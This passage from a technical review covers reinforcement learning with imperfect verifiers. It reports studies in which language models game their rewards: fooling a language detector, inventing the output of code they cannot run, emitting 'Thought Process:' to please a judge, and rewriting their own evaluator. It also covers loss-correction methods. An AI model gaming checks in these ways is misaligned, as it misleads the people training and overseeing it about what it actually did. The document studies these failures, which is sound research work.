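
Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo3-7B ended more than 13 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little harm. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so almost every correct answer failed at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo fooled the language detector by repeating English words, and both then continued to learn arithmetic.

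Systematic false positives did lasting damage. A verifier that accepted nearly right answers was accepting almost all wrong answers by about step 50. All four attempts at a problem then got the same reward, so their advantages were zero. Performance plateaus in this case because the model keeps the skill it has gained but gets no further signal to improve it.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. The model trained on "Certainly" opened with that word and then did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. The model trained on "python" wrote code it could not run and made up the output. For the problem above, it answered −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637. It got the full reward for this, while honest attempts that ended in a wrong answer got none. It lost almost all of its ability to do the task.

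### Which triggers do the most damage

To predict these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t*. If *S*<sub>t</sub> is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and *A*\* is the advantage an output would get from a perfect verifier, then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

The conditional advantage is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. For example, in a group of four answers with two correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears only in the two wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −1 in that group, and a phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.

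They then took about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo3-7B already used in 5% to 15% of its outputs and trained a separate model with each phrase as the trigger. Four of these models show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
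| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because the model learned them along with correct arithmetic. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start. The common phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt endlessly. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and it disappeared from the model's outputs as the model learned to solve the problems.

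Exploit traces have an intended reward of zero by definition, so their conditional advantage can't be positive. By this account, common exploits should ruin training and rare ones should fade. The rare phrases did fade, but on a task where honest accuracy could climb to about 90%. On problems that honest attempts rarely solve, an exploit competes with far fewer honest successes, so even a rare one could probably spread.

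Other variations confirm that the initial error rate is a poor predictor of training results. Egashira and colleagues modified the verifier that accepted nearly right answers so that it accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the models trained on it did worse, especially OLMo. Accepting errors on one side probably trained the models to aim too high or too low, while accepting them on both sides kept the models centred on the right answer.

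A less reliable trigger did less damage. When "python" earned a false acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model didn't exploit the trigger at all. This is likely because honest answers earn more reward than the trigger once the model gets most problems right. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that made the other models collapse had no effect on it. A larger model, OLMo3-32B, showed the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse as the smaller ones.

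Finally, Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one on some of the training steps. Doing this on one step in ten turned most of the plateaus into delays. It only slowed the collapse caused by "python", and preventing that collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so nearly all the learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier.

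### Leaky tests that did little harm

Planted triggers work on every problem, but many real false positives work only on some. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how these affect training. MBPP's original tests, about three per task, let some wrong programs through, and a later project wrote about 100 extra tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks with each set of tests, in five pairs of 400-step runs, and published the planned analysis in advance.

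The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. On new tasks graded with the extra tests, they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The leak inflated the training score without measurably reducing ability.

The models also didn't exploit the leak more over time. The share of false positives among accepted programs was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained two other model families for 800 steps and again found no growth, although one comparison could easily have missed a modest rise. On close inspection, about half of the 2,821 false positives from the first family were actually wrong programs. The others included correct programs that failed because of faults in the extra tests.

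Zhang concludes that the leaky tests selected mistakes the models already made and didn't teach them new ones. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs when Zhang filtered their programs with the same tests. Even on the task where one model's false positives were most common, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so the model hadn't settled on a single wrong program. A leakiness score computed from 16 samples per task from the untrained model also predicted where the later false positives would fall, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

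These errors are instance-dependent and persistent, since the same wrong program passes every time, but they have no trigger that carries over from one task to the next. A program that mishandles empty lists might pass the tests for one task, but writing such programs for other tasks earns no reward. "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, so every problem pushed the model toward using it.

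The finding is limited to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, all trained on the same 250 tasks, and larger models might find more general flaws. Training also didn't favor correct programs over false positives, because both get the same advantage when they appear in the same group. In 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted program, all the accepted ones were false positives. If a team reused the accepted programs as training data, around 7% of that data would be false positives, counting only the programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong.

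### What decides the outcome

Gupta and Joshi attribute the outcome of training to three factors. The first is whether the errors are random flips, leaky tests or general triggers. The second is what the model tended to do before training, since a model that never produces a trigger can't learn to use it. The third is the training setup: how long training lasts, how strongly it keeps the model near its starting point, and how much reward the model can earn without exploiting errors.

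These factors explain why similar flaws have led to different results. In one study from the survey, a judge tended to accept any response that opened like reasoning, and after training, 94.26% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten otherwise identical runs on math problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs that the judge accepted. The judge had the same flaw in all ten runs, and whether a model found it was partly luck. Where models could rewrite their own evaluator, their first attempts often failed and they went back to honest solutions. When rewards for honest solutions were scarce, they tried the exploit again and succeeded.

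How a model handles random flips is also a poor guide to how it will handle an exploit, so the two kinds of error can call for different models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random flips but resisted learning to hack a test program, even after training on examples of hacking. Two Qwen models of similar size did learn to hack it.

A low error rate measured before training is reassuring only if the model can't learn to trigger the errors. Methods that correct the gradient with known error rates have the same limitation, because they assume class-conditional noise. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and none trained agents on long tasks with tools, where audits find many of current models' exploits.

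### From reinforcement learning to filtered fine-tuning

All the experiments above used reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on accepted traces differs from it in ways that matter for noise. The simplest comparison assumes that fine-tuning reproduces the accepted traces perfectly, as in the target distribution of ReST-EM. Each round then changes the odds of a wrong trace on a given problem like this:

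$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{\rho^+}{1-\rho^-}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The multiplier is below 1 exactly when *J* is positive, so the boundary found by Rad and colleagues carries over in this idealized case. But a positive *J* guarantees only that the accepted traces are better than the unfiltered ones, and most of them can still be wrong. If a model gets 5% of answers right and a verifier flips 40% of its verdicts, as in Lv and colleagues' experiment, the filter keeps 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so 93% of the kept traces are wrong. If the verifier makes new random errors every round, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of 1.5 each time, and the model needs about ten rounds to reach 72%, compared with one round with a clean verifier.

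Reinforcement learning can make up for a weak signal over hundreds of small updates. Self-training pipelines often run for only a few rounds, so they probably tolerate less random noise than the experiments with flipped rewards suggest.

Exploits are worse still, because they pass every time. The hard problems in the invented pool had 300 exploits, 85 genuine traces and 1,615 honest failures. The verifier accepted 300 of the 1,915 traces that should have failed, or 15.7%, which gives *J* = 0.84. If the model fits the accepted traces perfectly, 78% of its new traces on these problems will be wrong after one round. Although *J* starts the same for both kinds of error, the next round of filtering reduces this share only if the errors are random. The verifier would then accept 15.7% of the wrong traces, and their share of the next training set would fall to 36%. If the errors are exploits, it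 would accept all the wrong traces, and the share would stay at 78%.

Two features of filtered fine-tuning may reduce the damage. First, the outcome filter leaves out failed honest attempts, so the model has less reason to unlearn whatever was useful in them. In GRPO, a failed honest attempt gets a negative advantage when an exploit in its group passes, and Egashira and colleagues blame this negative signal for part of the collapse under "python". Second, a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws all its traces from the starting model, so a rare trigger couldn't take over the outputs entirely, the way the triggers did in reinforcement learning, where every batch came from an updated model. A trigger that appears in 5% of outputs, on problems where honest attempts pass 20% of the time, would make up 21% of the kept traces after one round.

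Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that every wrong label adds to the loss in classification, but in reinforcement learning a wrong reference answer does so only if the model writes a trace that matches it. They call a wrong reference *active* if the model can produce it and *inactive* if it can't. Outcome filtering has the same protection, because the filter rejects every trace for a problem with an inactive reference and so adds nothing false to the training data.

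An inactive reference, meaning a wrong answer that the model doesn't produce, still wastes a training problem. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 800 problems with such references, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% when a tenth of the references were wrong and 36.1% when half were. The model also loses its protection against learning these errors if a team adds traces from people or another model, because it then learns from wrong traces that it might never have written itself.

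## Estimating error rates and correcting the loss

A team can sometimes compensate for wrong labels without finding them. If it knows that annotators record 20% of wolves as dogs, it can adjust the training loss so that the errors cancel on average, without discarding any photographs. This would be useful in self-training, where finding the exploits could mean reading thousands of traces. But the team needs an estimate of the error rates, and the correction works only if the noise is class-conditional.

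### Correcting a loss when the rates are known

The *transition matrix* *T* gives the probability that each true label turns into each recorded label. In the invented pool, the verifier's only errors were the 400 exploits it accepted, which gives this matrix:

| Verdict the designers want | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Reject (5,175 traces) | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| Accept (4,825 traces) | 0% | 100% |

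For any verifier with false-positive rate ρ<sup>+</sup> and false-negative rate ρ<sup>−</sup>, the matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\rho^+ & \rho^+ \\ \rho^- & 1-\rho^- \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det T = 1-\rho^+-\rho^- = J$$

Its determinant is Youden's index *J*, so the matrix has an inverse unless *J* is zero.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to use known rates when there are two classes. Let ℓ(*t*, *y*) be the ordinary loss of a prediction *t* when the label is *y*, let −*y* be the other label, and let ρ<sub>y</sub> be the probability that a true *y* gets the wrong recorded label. For an example with recorded label *y*, the corrected loss is

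$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}}$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random errors, equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a dog rather than a wolf, and both error rates are 20%. The ordinary loss is 0.105 if the label is "dog" and 2.303 if it is "wolf". The corrected loss is −0.627 if the recorded label is "dog" and 3.035 if it is "wolf". If the animal is a dog, the recorded label is "dog" 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss for "dog".

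The corrected loss values are further apart than the ordinary ones, so estimating their average accurately takes more data. Natarajan and colleagues require the two error rates to add up to less than 1, and their bound on the final error loosens in proportion to 1/*J*. On one synthetic dataset, their methods still reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues extended the method to neural networks with many classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016). Their *backward correction* multiplies the losses for all possible labels by the inverse of *T*, and the formula above is the two-class case. Their *forward correction* instead multiplies the network's probabilities by *T*, which turns a prediction of the true label into a prediction of the recorded one, and then computes the loss against the recorded label. In the dog example,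 the probability of 0.9 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the loss for a recorded "dog" is 0.30.

The forward version guarantees only that the best possible model is the same as with clean labels; its loss is not an unbiased estimate of the clean-label loss. It usually worked better than the backward version, perhaps because it avoids inverting the matrix. In one experiment, Patrini and colleagues relabelled 60% of the images of certain handwritten digits as similar-looking digits. Accuracy was 53.0% without correction, 93.0% with backward correction and 97.3% with forward correction.

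### Estimating the rates from noisy labels

Those results used the true matrix, which a team would rarely know. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from *anchor points*, examples that certainly belong to one class. If a photograph certainly shows a wolf, the probability that its recorded label is "dog" is the rate at which wolves are mislabeled as dogs. To find anchor points, they train a network on the noisy labels and pick, for each class, the example with the highest predicted probability of that class. The network's predicted probabilities for that example then fill one row of the matrix.

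The method assumes that anchor points exist and that the network predicts the noisy labels accurately. The second assumption can fail badly. When 60% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, were wrong, forward correction reached 68.4% accuracy with the true matrix but 15.9% with the estimated one. Training without correction reached 17.1%. On film reviews labeled positive or negative, using the estimated matrix barely lowered accuracy.

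A verifier has only two labels, but exploits still make its error rates hard to estimate from anchor points. Suppose a network learned to predict the verdicts in the invented pool perfectly. It would give honest failures no chance of acceptance and exploits a 100% chance. The anchor point for "reject" would be an honest failure, so the estimated false-positive rate would be zero instead of 7.7%, and the loss would not be corrected for false positives. The better the network predicted the verdicts, the more completely the estimate would miss the exploits. An outcome filter makes this worse by removing all the rejected traces the network could learn from.

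*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that different combinations of true labels and transition matrices can produce the same recorded labels, so nobody can recover both without a further assumption. For example, the verifier accepted 52.25% of the traces in the pool, which is consistent with 48.25% genuine traces and a false-positive rate of 7.7%, or with 52.25% genuine traces and a perfect verifier.

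Several noisy labels for each example can replace the anchor points. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that three are enough to identify the matrix if their errors are independent given the true label. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof by Liu and colleagues that two are not enough when the error rates vary from example to example. Two are too few because there are three unknowns: the probability that the true label is "correct", and the two error rates. Two verdicts with the same error rates provide only two useful figures, how often one verdict is "accept" and how often both are. A third verdict adds a third figure, how often all three are "accept".

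Three verdicts on an exploit are unlikely to be independent. Running the same test suite three times gives the same verdict each time. Three different answer checkers will all accept an answer leaked through a problem ID, because the answer is right. The estimator would count their agreement as evidence that the trace is genuine. Language-model judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

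### The same correction for rewards

Reinforcement learning uses the verdict as a reward, so the correction can go there:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

With class-conditional noise, the average observed reward is ρ<sup>+</sup> + *J r*\*, so subtracting ρ<sup>+</sup> and dividing by *J* recovers *r*\*. In the invented pool, ρ<sup>+</sup> is 0.077 and *J* is 0.923. An accepted trace therefore gets (1 − 0.077)/0.923 = 1, and a rejected trace gets −0.077/0.923, or about −0.08.

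The 5,225 accepted traces get a total reward of 5,225 and the 4,775 rejected traces get a total of −400, so the sum is 4,825, which correctly matches the number of genuine traces. But the 400 is subtracted from the honest failures, while every exploit still gets a reward of 1.

If errors were random, the correction would be unbiased for every trace that should fail. Each would have a 7.7% chance of getting 1 and would otherwise get −0.08, so its average would be zero, as intended. But an exploit passes every time, so its average is 1. The correction is therefore unbiased only when averaged over all traces that should fail. Within that group, it is biased upward for exploits and downward for the other traces.

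### Why exploits get equal credit

No choice of rates can fix this. Let *g*(*r̃*, *x*) be any correction that depends only on the verdict and the problem. Suppose *y* is a genuine trace and *y′* an exploit for the same problem *x*, and the verifier accepts both. Then

$$g(\tilde r(x,y),\,x) = g(1,x) = g(\tilde r(x,y'),\,x)$$

so the two traces get the same corrected reward. GRPO subtracts the same mean from both and divides both by the same standard deviation, which leaves their advantages equal too. Estimating separate rates for easy and hard problems changes only what the failures get. In the pool, a rejected trace would get −0.03 on an easy problem and −0.19 on a hard one, while an accepted trace would still get 1 on either.

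Outcome filtering leaves only accepted traces, so a correction based on the verdict alone multiplies the whole loss by a constant. This has much the same effect as changing the learning rate.

Separate rates for each problem can help a little more, because a team can then give less weight to problems where exploits are common. In the invented pool, the team could weight each accepted trace by the share of genuine traces at its difficulty, which is 0.98 for easy problems and 0.22 for hard ones. The contamination rate by weight would then fall from 7.7% to 3.4%. On the hard problems it would stay at 78%, and the 85 genuine solutions there, the scarcest data in the pool, would lose more than three quarters of their influence.

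Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured this kind of tie directly. Their models had to explain why an access-control program allows or blocks a request. The program is fully known, so they could compute which facts about the request determined the decision. They compared pairs of explanations of different quality and counted how often a verifier rated the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. A verifier that checked only the decision scored 50.4%, about chance. Correcting its rewards for known error rates would not break the ties.

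Training a 4-billion-parameter model with that verifier taught it almost nothing about reasons. Nearly every attempt had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal. The model's score for citing the right facts went from 0.731 to 0.714, while training on an exact measure of the reasons raised it to 0.871. This is one narrow task, but its intended reward is computed rather than based on another judge's opinion.

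### Where correction has helped

Correction can still help when the errors are of the kind it assumes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived two versions for language models in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward version uses the corrected reward above. The forward version reweights the terms of the gradient so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with clean rewards. It needs only the false-negative rate.

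The false-negative rate, ρ<sup>−</sup>, is enough to correct the direction of learning. If accepted traces get a weight of ρ<sup>−</sup> and rejected ones get ρ<sup>−</sup> − 1, a trace that deserves to pass averages zero and one that deserves to fail averages −*J*. The first average is higher whenever *J* is positive, whatever the false-positive rate is. In the invented pool, which has no false negatives, accepted traces would get 0 and rejected ones −1. Accepted exploits and genuine traces would again have the same weight, and all the learning would come from making failed attempts less likely. An outcome filter would remove those failed attempts and leave only traces with a weight of zero.

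Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. In a test where the verifier wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. The larger gain came from repairing false negatives, which an outcome filter would have left out of the training data.

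In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested a correction that uses both rates. They first flipped rewards at random with known probabilities, so that every assumption held. With a 30% false-positive rate and a 40% false-negative rate, correction raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 24.87% to 31.58%. Training without noise reached 52.24%, so correction recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy, even under ideal conditions. At these error rates (*J* = 0.3), the corrected rewards are right on average but vary widely from batch to batch.

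They then used real reward models, which score answers without seeing a reference solution. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 52.52% to 59.21% with one reward model and from 63.98% to 68.50% with another. On programming tasks, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.49 points for one model and 0.13 for the other.

Most of these experiments used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes ρ<sup>+</sup> from the corrected reward, leaving only the division by *J*. For the reward model behind the largest gain, this multiplies every advantage by 1.7. That gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which can matter in a short training run, but training favours the same traces as before. A team might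 get much of the benefit by lowering the penalty.

In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. This raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 2.65 points with one reward model and 2.81 points with another. They also tried the correction with the usual standard deviation, which by their proof should change nothing. Those runs scored 3.65 points lower and 0.76 points higher than the uncorrected ones. These differences are presumably due to chance, so the gains of 2.65 and 2.81 points could be too.

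How the team estimated the rates matters more for exploits. They set aside 20% of the problems and altered half of the correct solutions by changing numbers in the mathematics or adding bugs to the code. The false-positive rate is the share of these altered solutions that the reward model accepted. It was 2.0% for one of the mathematics reward models, but a model in training will make different mistakes from the ones the team inserted. If none of the altered solutions contains an exploit, the estimate won't measure how often the reward model accepts exploits.

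*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the same correction to agents that operate a computer, where a vision model judges whether the agent completed its task. It traces the idea to Wang and colleagues' 2020 work on rewards corrupted according to a confusion matrix, which is a transition matrix for rewards. The corrected reward's bias approaches zero as the amount of data grows, provided the judge separates successes from failures well enough. But if an agent learns to make an unfinished task look finished on screen, the judge will be wrong about that behaviour every time. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of Cai and colleagues' correction or El Mansouri and colleagues' correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

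### Wrong answers that the model already favours

The clearest failure so far involves wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from a dataset that earlier researchers had built from wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A model trained on these answers had performed within 5% of one trained on clean data, which suggested that wrong labels hardly mattered.

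Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. In some cases the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the checker missed an equivalent form. They had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, compared the "wrong" answers with them using a program and a second model, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Training on the remaining data gave a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on clean data, and no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box.

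Zhu and Kang then tested five improved algorithms on data with half of the references wrong. One was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which they gave the true noise rates so that estimation error could not explain a poor result. None of the five beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data.

A single average error rate combines problems that need opposite training updates. On a problem with a right reference, the verifier makes no errors and *J* is 1. On a problem with a wrong reference, it rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong answers that match. If 40% of the model's wrong answers match, ρ<sup>−</sup> is 1, ρ<sup>+</sup> is 0.4, and *J* is −0.4. The update should be reversed on these problems, but a correction that uses one positive *J* for the whole dataset doesn't reverse it on any problem.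 Zhu and Kang report that the average training reward was 149% higher on the wrong references, which the model already favoured, than on the clean ones.

Human errors gave a similar result. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. Forward correction did not consistently improve results, and with one 120-billion-parameter model it did significantly worse than plain GRPO.

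With a separate *J* for each problem, the formula would handle the wrong references. At *J* = −0.4, an answer that matches the wrong reference gets −1.5 and any other answer gets 1, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. But to know that *J* is negative for a problem, the team has to know that its reference is wrong, and then it could simply replace or delete the reference. Yang and colleagues instead revise the labels directly during training, and report gains of 3.6% to 3.9%. Such a method doesn't help with an exploit that reaches the right answer, because the label is already correct.

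### Rates that depend on the trace

One response is to let the error rates vary with the trace as well as the problem. Exploits and genuine traces can then have different rates, which removes the tie between them. Suppose all 400 exploits in the invented pool open a file called "answers" and no other trace does. The false-positive rate is then 100% among the traces that open the file and zero among the rest.

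The correction formula doesn't work for the traces that open the file. With ρ<sup>+</sup> = 1 and no false negatives, *J* is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The verifier accepts these traces whatever their quality, so its verdict can't separate good ones from bad ones. The team could set their reward to zero if it knew they were exploits. It can't learn this from the verifier accepting all 400, because the same thing would happen if the file contained useful notes and all 400 traces were genuine.

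Somebody therefore has to label some traces by how they reached their answers. El Mansouri and colleagues give a bound on how many labels are enough. To estimate *J* to within a fraction δ, with a probability of error of at most η, it is enough to have

$$m \geq \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\,\log\frac{4}{\eta}$$

traces that deserve to pass and as many that deserve to fail. For an accuracy of 10% with 95% confidence, the hard problems in the pool would need about 1,230 of each, and they have only 85 genuine traces. The bound is cautious and fewer labels might do, but a team that wants separate rates for many kinds of trace has to meet the requirement for each kind.

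The labels also have to come from the model's own traces, because altered solutions like those of El Mansouri and colleagues would not include a file called "answers". A rate estimated from this month's traces may not hold once training has made a different exploit common.

With enough labels of this kind, the team could estimate the probability that an accepted trace with given features is genuine. A model that does this is a trace detector, which the team could use to discard or down-weight traces without a transition matrix.

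## What networks learn first: regularities, exceptions and exploits

Labelling traces by how they reached their answers is slow. Many noisy-label methods avoid this step by using signals from the model's training. An image classifier usually learns the correct labels in its training data before the wrong ones, so for a while its predictions are more accurate than the labels it is trained on. If a model likewise learned from exploit traces later than from the others, a team could use the early phase of training to find the exploit traces, or stop training before the model learned from them.

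### Networks can memorize anything, but not at once

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. The network still learned to match 100% of the training labels. On new images it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing, while the same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75%. Another network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on true ones, so a good fit to the training data is no evidence that the labels are right.

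The order of learning is more informative. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for a single pass through the data. It got many real images right every time and others wrong every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, all the examples were about equally hard. They concluded that the easy images fit simple patterns that many images share.

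They then corrupted between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as the network went on to fit the wrong ones. A larger dataset also slowed the fitting of noise much more than the fitting of real data, as one would expect if the network has to store each random example separately.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, explain the order with the gradient of the loss. For a linear classifier with *n* examples, it is

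$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i\,(p_i - y_i)$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the predicted probability of a class and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the recorded label is that class and 0 otherwise. An example's influence therefore depends on the gap between the prediction and the label. Suppose there are two classes and 20% of the labels are wrong. At the start, every prediction is 0.5 and every example has the same influence, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones by four to one.

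Now suppose the model has learned to give the true class a probability of 0.8 on every image. The gap is 0.2 for a correct label and 0.8 for a wrong one, and the two groups balance, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8. The shared pattern can't lower the loss further, but the model can still lower it by using details that set individual images apart, and this is how it memorizes the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues prove that both phases occur even in a linear classifier if the data have enough dimensions. Their proof assumes that most labels are correct.

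Their method, early-learning regularization, keeps a running average *t*<sub>i</sub> of the model's past predictions for each example and adds a term to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{ELR}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \log\left(1 - \langle p_i, t_i\rangle\right)$$

The inner product ⟨*p*<sub>i</sub>, *t*<sub>i</sub>⟩ is large when the current prediction agrees with the earlier ones, which makes the added term strongly negative. Abandoning an early prediction to fit a wrong label therefore raises this part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy from 81.88% to 89.15% when 40% of the labels were randomized, and from 80.11% to 90.12% when the errors instead switched labels from one class to another by a fixed rule. So wrong labels that share a pattern can still do little harm, as long as correct labels outnumber them.

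### The argument for trusting early predictions

These results support an inference that many noisy-label methods use:

1. Correctly labelled examples share patterns.
2. Wrong labels share no pattern, or only one that correct labels outnumber.
3. Networks learn widely shared patterns before they learn exceptions.
4. Early predictions are therefore mostly right, and an example that contradicts them is probably mislabelled.

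Exploits can violate the assumption that wrong labels are exceptions, because an exploit that works on many problems is itself a regularity. Copying the answer from a problem's ID works in both geometry and number theory, and a script that overwrites tests works on every programming task with the same test setup. The honest solutions to those problems have less in common, since each may need its own method, so the genuine traces are the exceptions.

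Genuine traces may not be the majority either. On the hard problems in the invented pool, a model trains on about 3.5 exploits for every genuine solution.

Lucky guesses are closer to random noise. If a model reaches the right option on one question through a confused argument about dates, and on another through a confused argument about seating plans, neither argument helps with a third question. Many of the wrong programs that pass leaky tests are similar, because their mistakes don't carry over from one task to the next. Early learning should offer some protection against these traces, but less if the lucky ones share a habit, such as ruling out two options and then picking one of the rest without a reason.

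### When the unwanted pattern comes first

Research on *shortcut learning* studies features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.34% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, while a network trained without the shortcut scored 96.41%. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the potential shortcut, the network scored 99.97%, so a shortcut did damage only when it was easier to learn than the task.

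The training loss on images with the usual colour quickly fell to zero, while the loss on the others rose at first. Nam and colleagues connect this to Arpit and colleagues' findings. In both cases the network learned the easy pattern first, but with random labels the easy pattern was the correct one.

Nam and colleagues train one network in a way that exaggerates its early preferences, and a second network that gives extra weight to the examples the first finds hard. With 99.5% of the images in the usual colour, this raised accuracy from 35.34% to 63.39%. Their approach is the opposite of Liu and colleagues', which pulls a model toward its early predictions, yet each method works on the data it was designed for. A pool of traces can contain both lucky guesses and a widespread exploit, which need opposite treatment, so knowing that the model fits a trace early isn't enough to decide how to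 treat it.

A network can rely on a shortcut even when it is no more reliable than the features the task is meant to teach. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined each photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1, so that either half of the image identified the class. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference, so the network had ignored the vehicles. On synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it could give at most 95% accuracy and more complex features could give 100%. By analogy, a model might learn a simple exploit that sometimes fails instead of learning to do the task honestly.

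*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how this happens. Once a network uses one feature to classify an example correctly, its prediction is close to the label, so the example contributes little gradient for learning other features. In a simple two-dimensional task, shifting the data slightly so that the network could separate the classes along one axis made it ignore the other axis. Longer training, dropout and weight decay didn't help.

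Fine-tuning on whole traces should limit this effect. If the prompt contains the answer, the model can learn to copy it, and then it learns little else from the answer tokens. But it is also trained on every line of a genuine derivation, and can still learn from those. With GRPO, by contrast, the model learns nothing more from a problem once every attempt at it passes by using an exploit.

Networks' tendency to learn shortcuts first can also help to detect them. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang and Dziugaite, 2023) proves that a network's early outputs separate the examples that contain the shortcut from the others. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that a sufficiently simple shortcut develops faster than the intended feature early in training. Exploit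 traces might therefore form a distinct group early on. The team would still have to work out which group contains the exploits. Group size is a poor guide, because exploits can be rare on easy problems and outnumber genuine traces on hard ones.

### Why more data may not help

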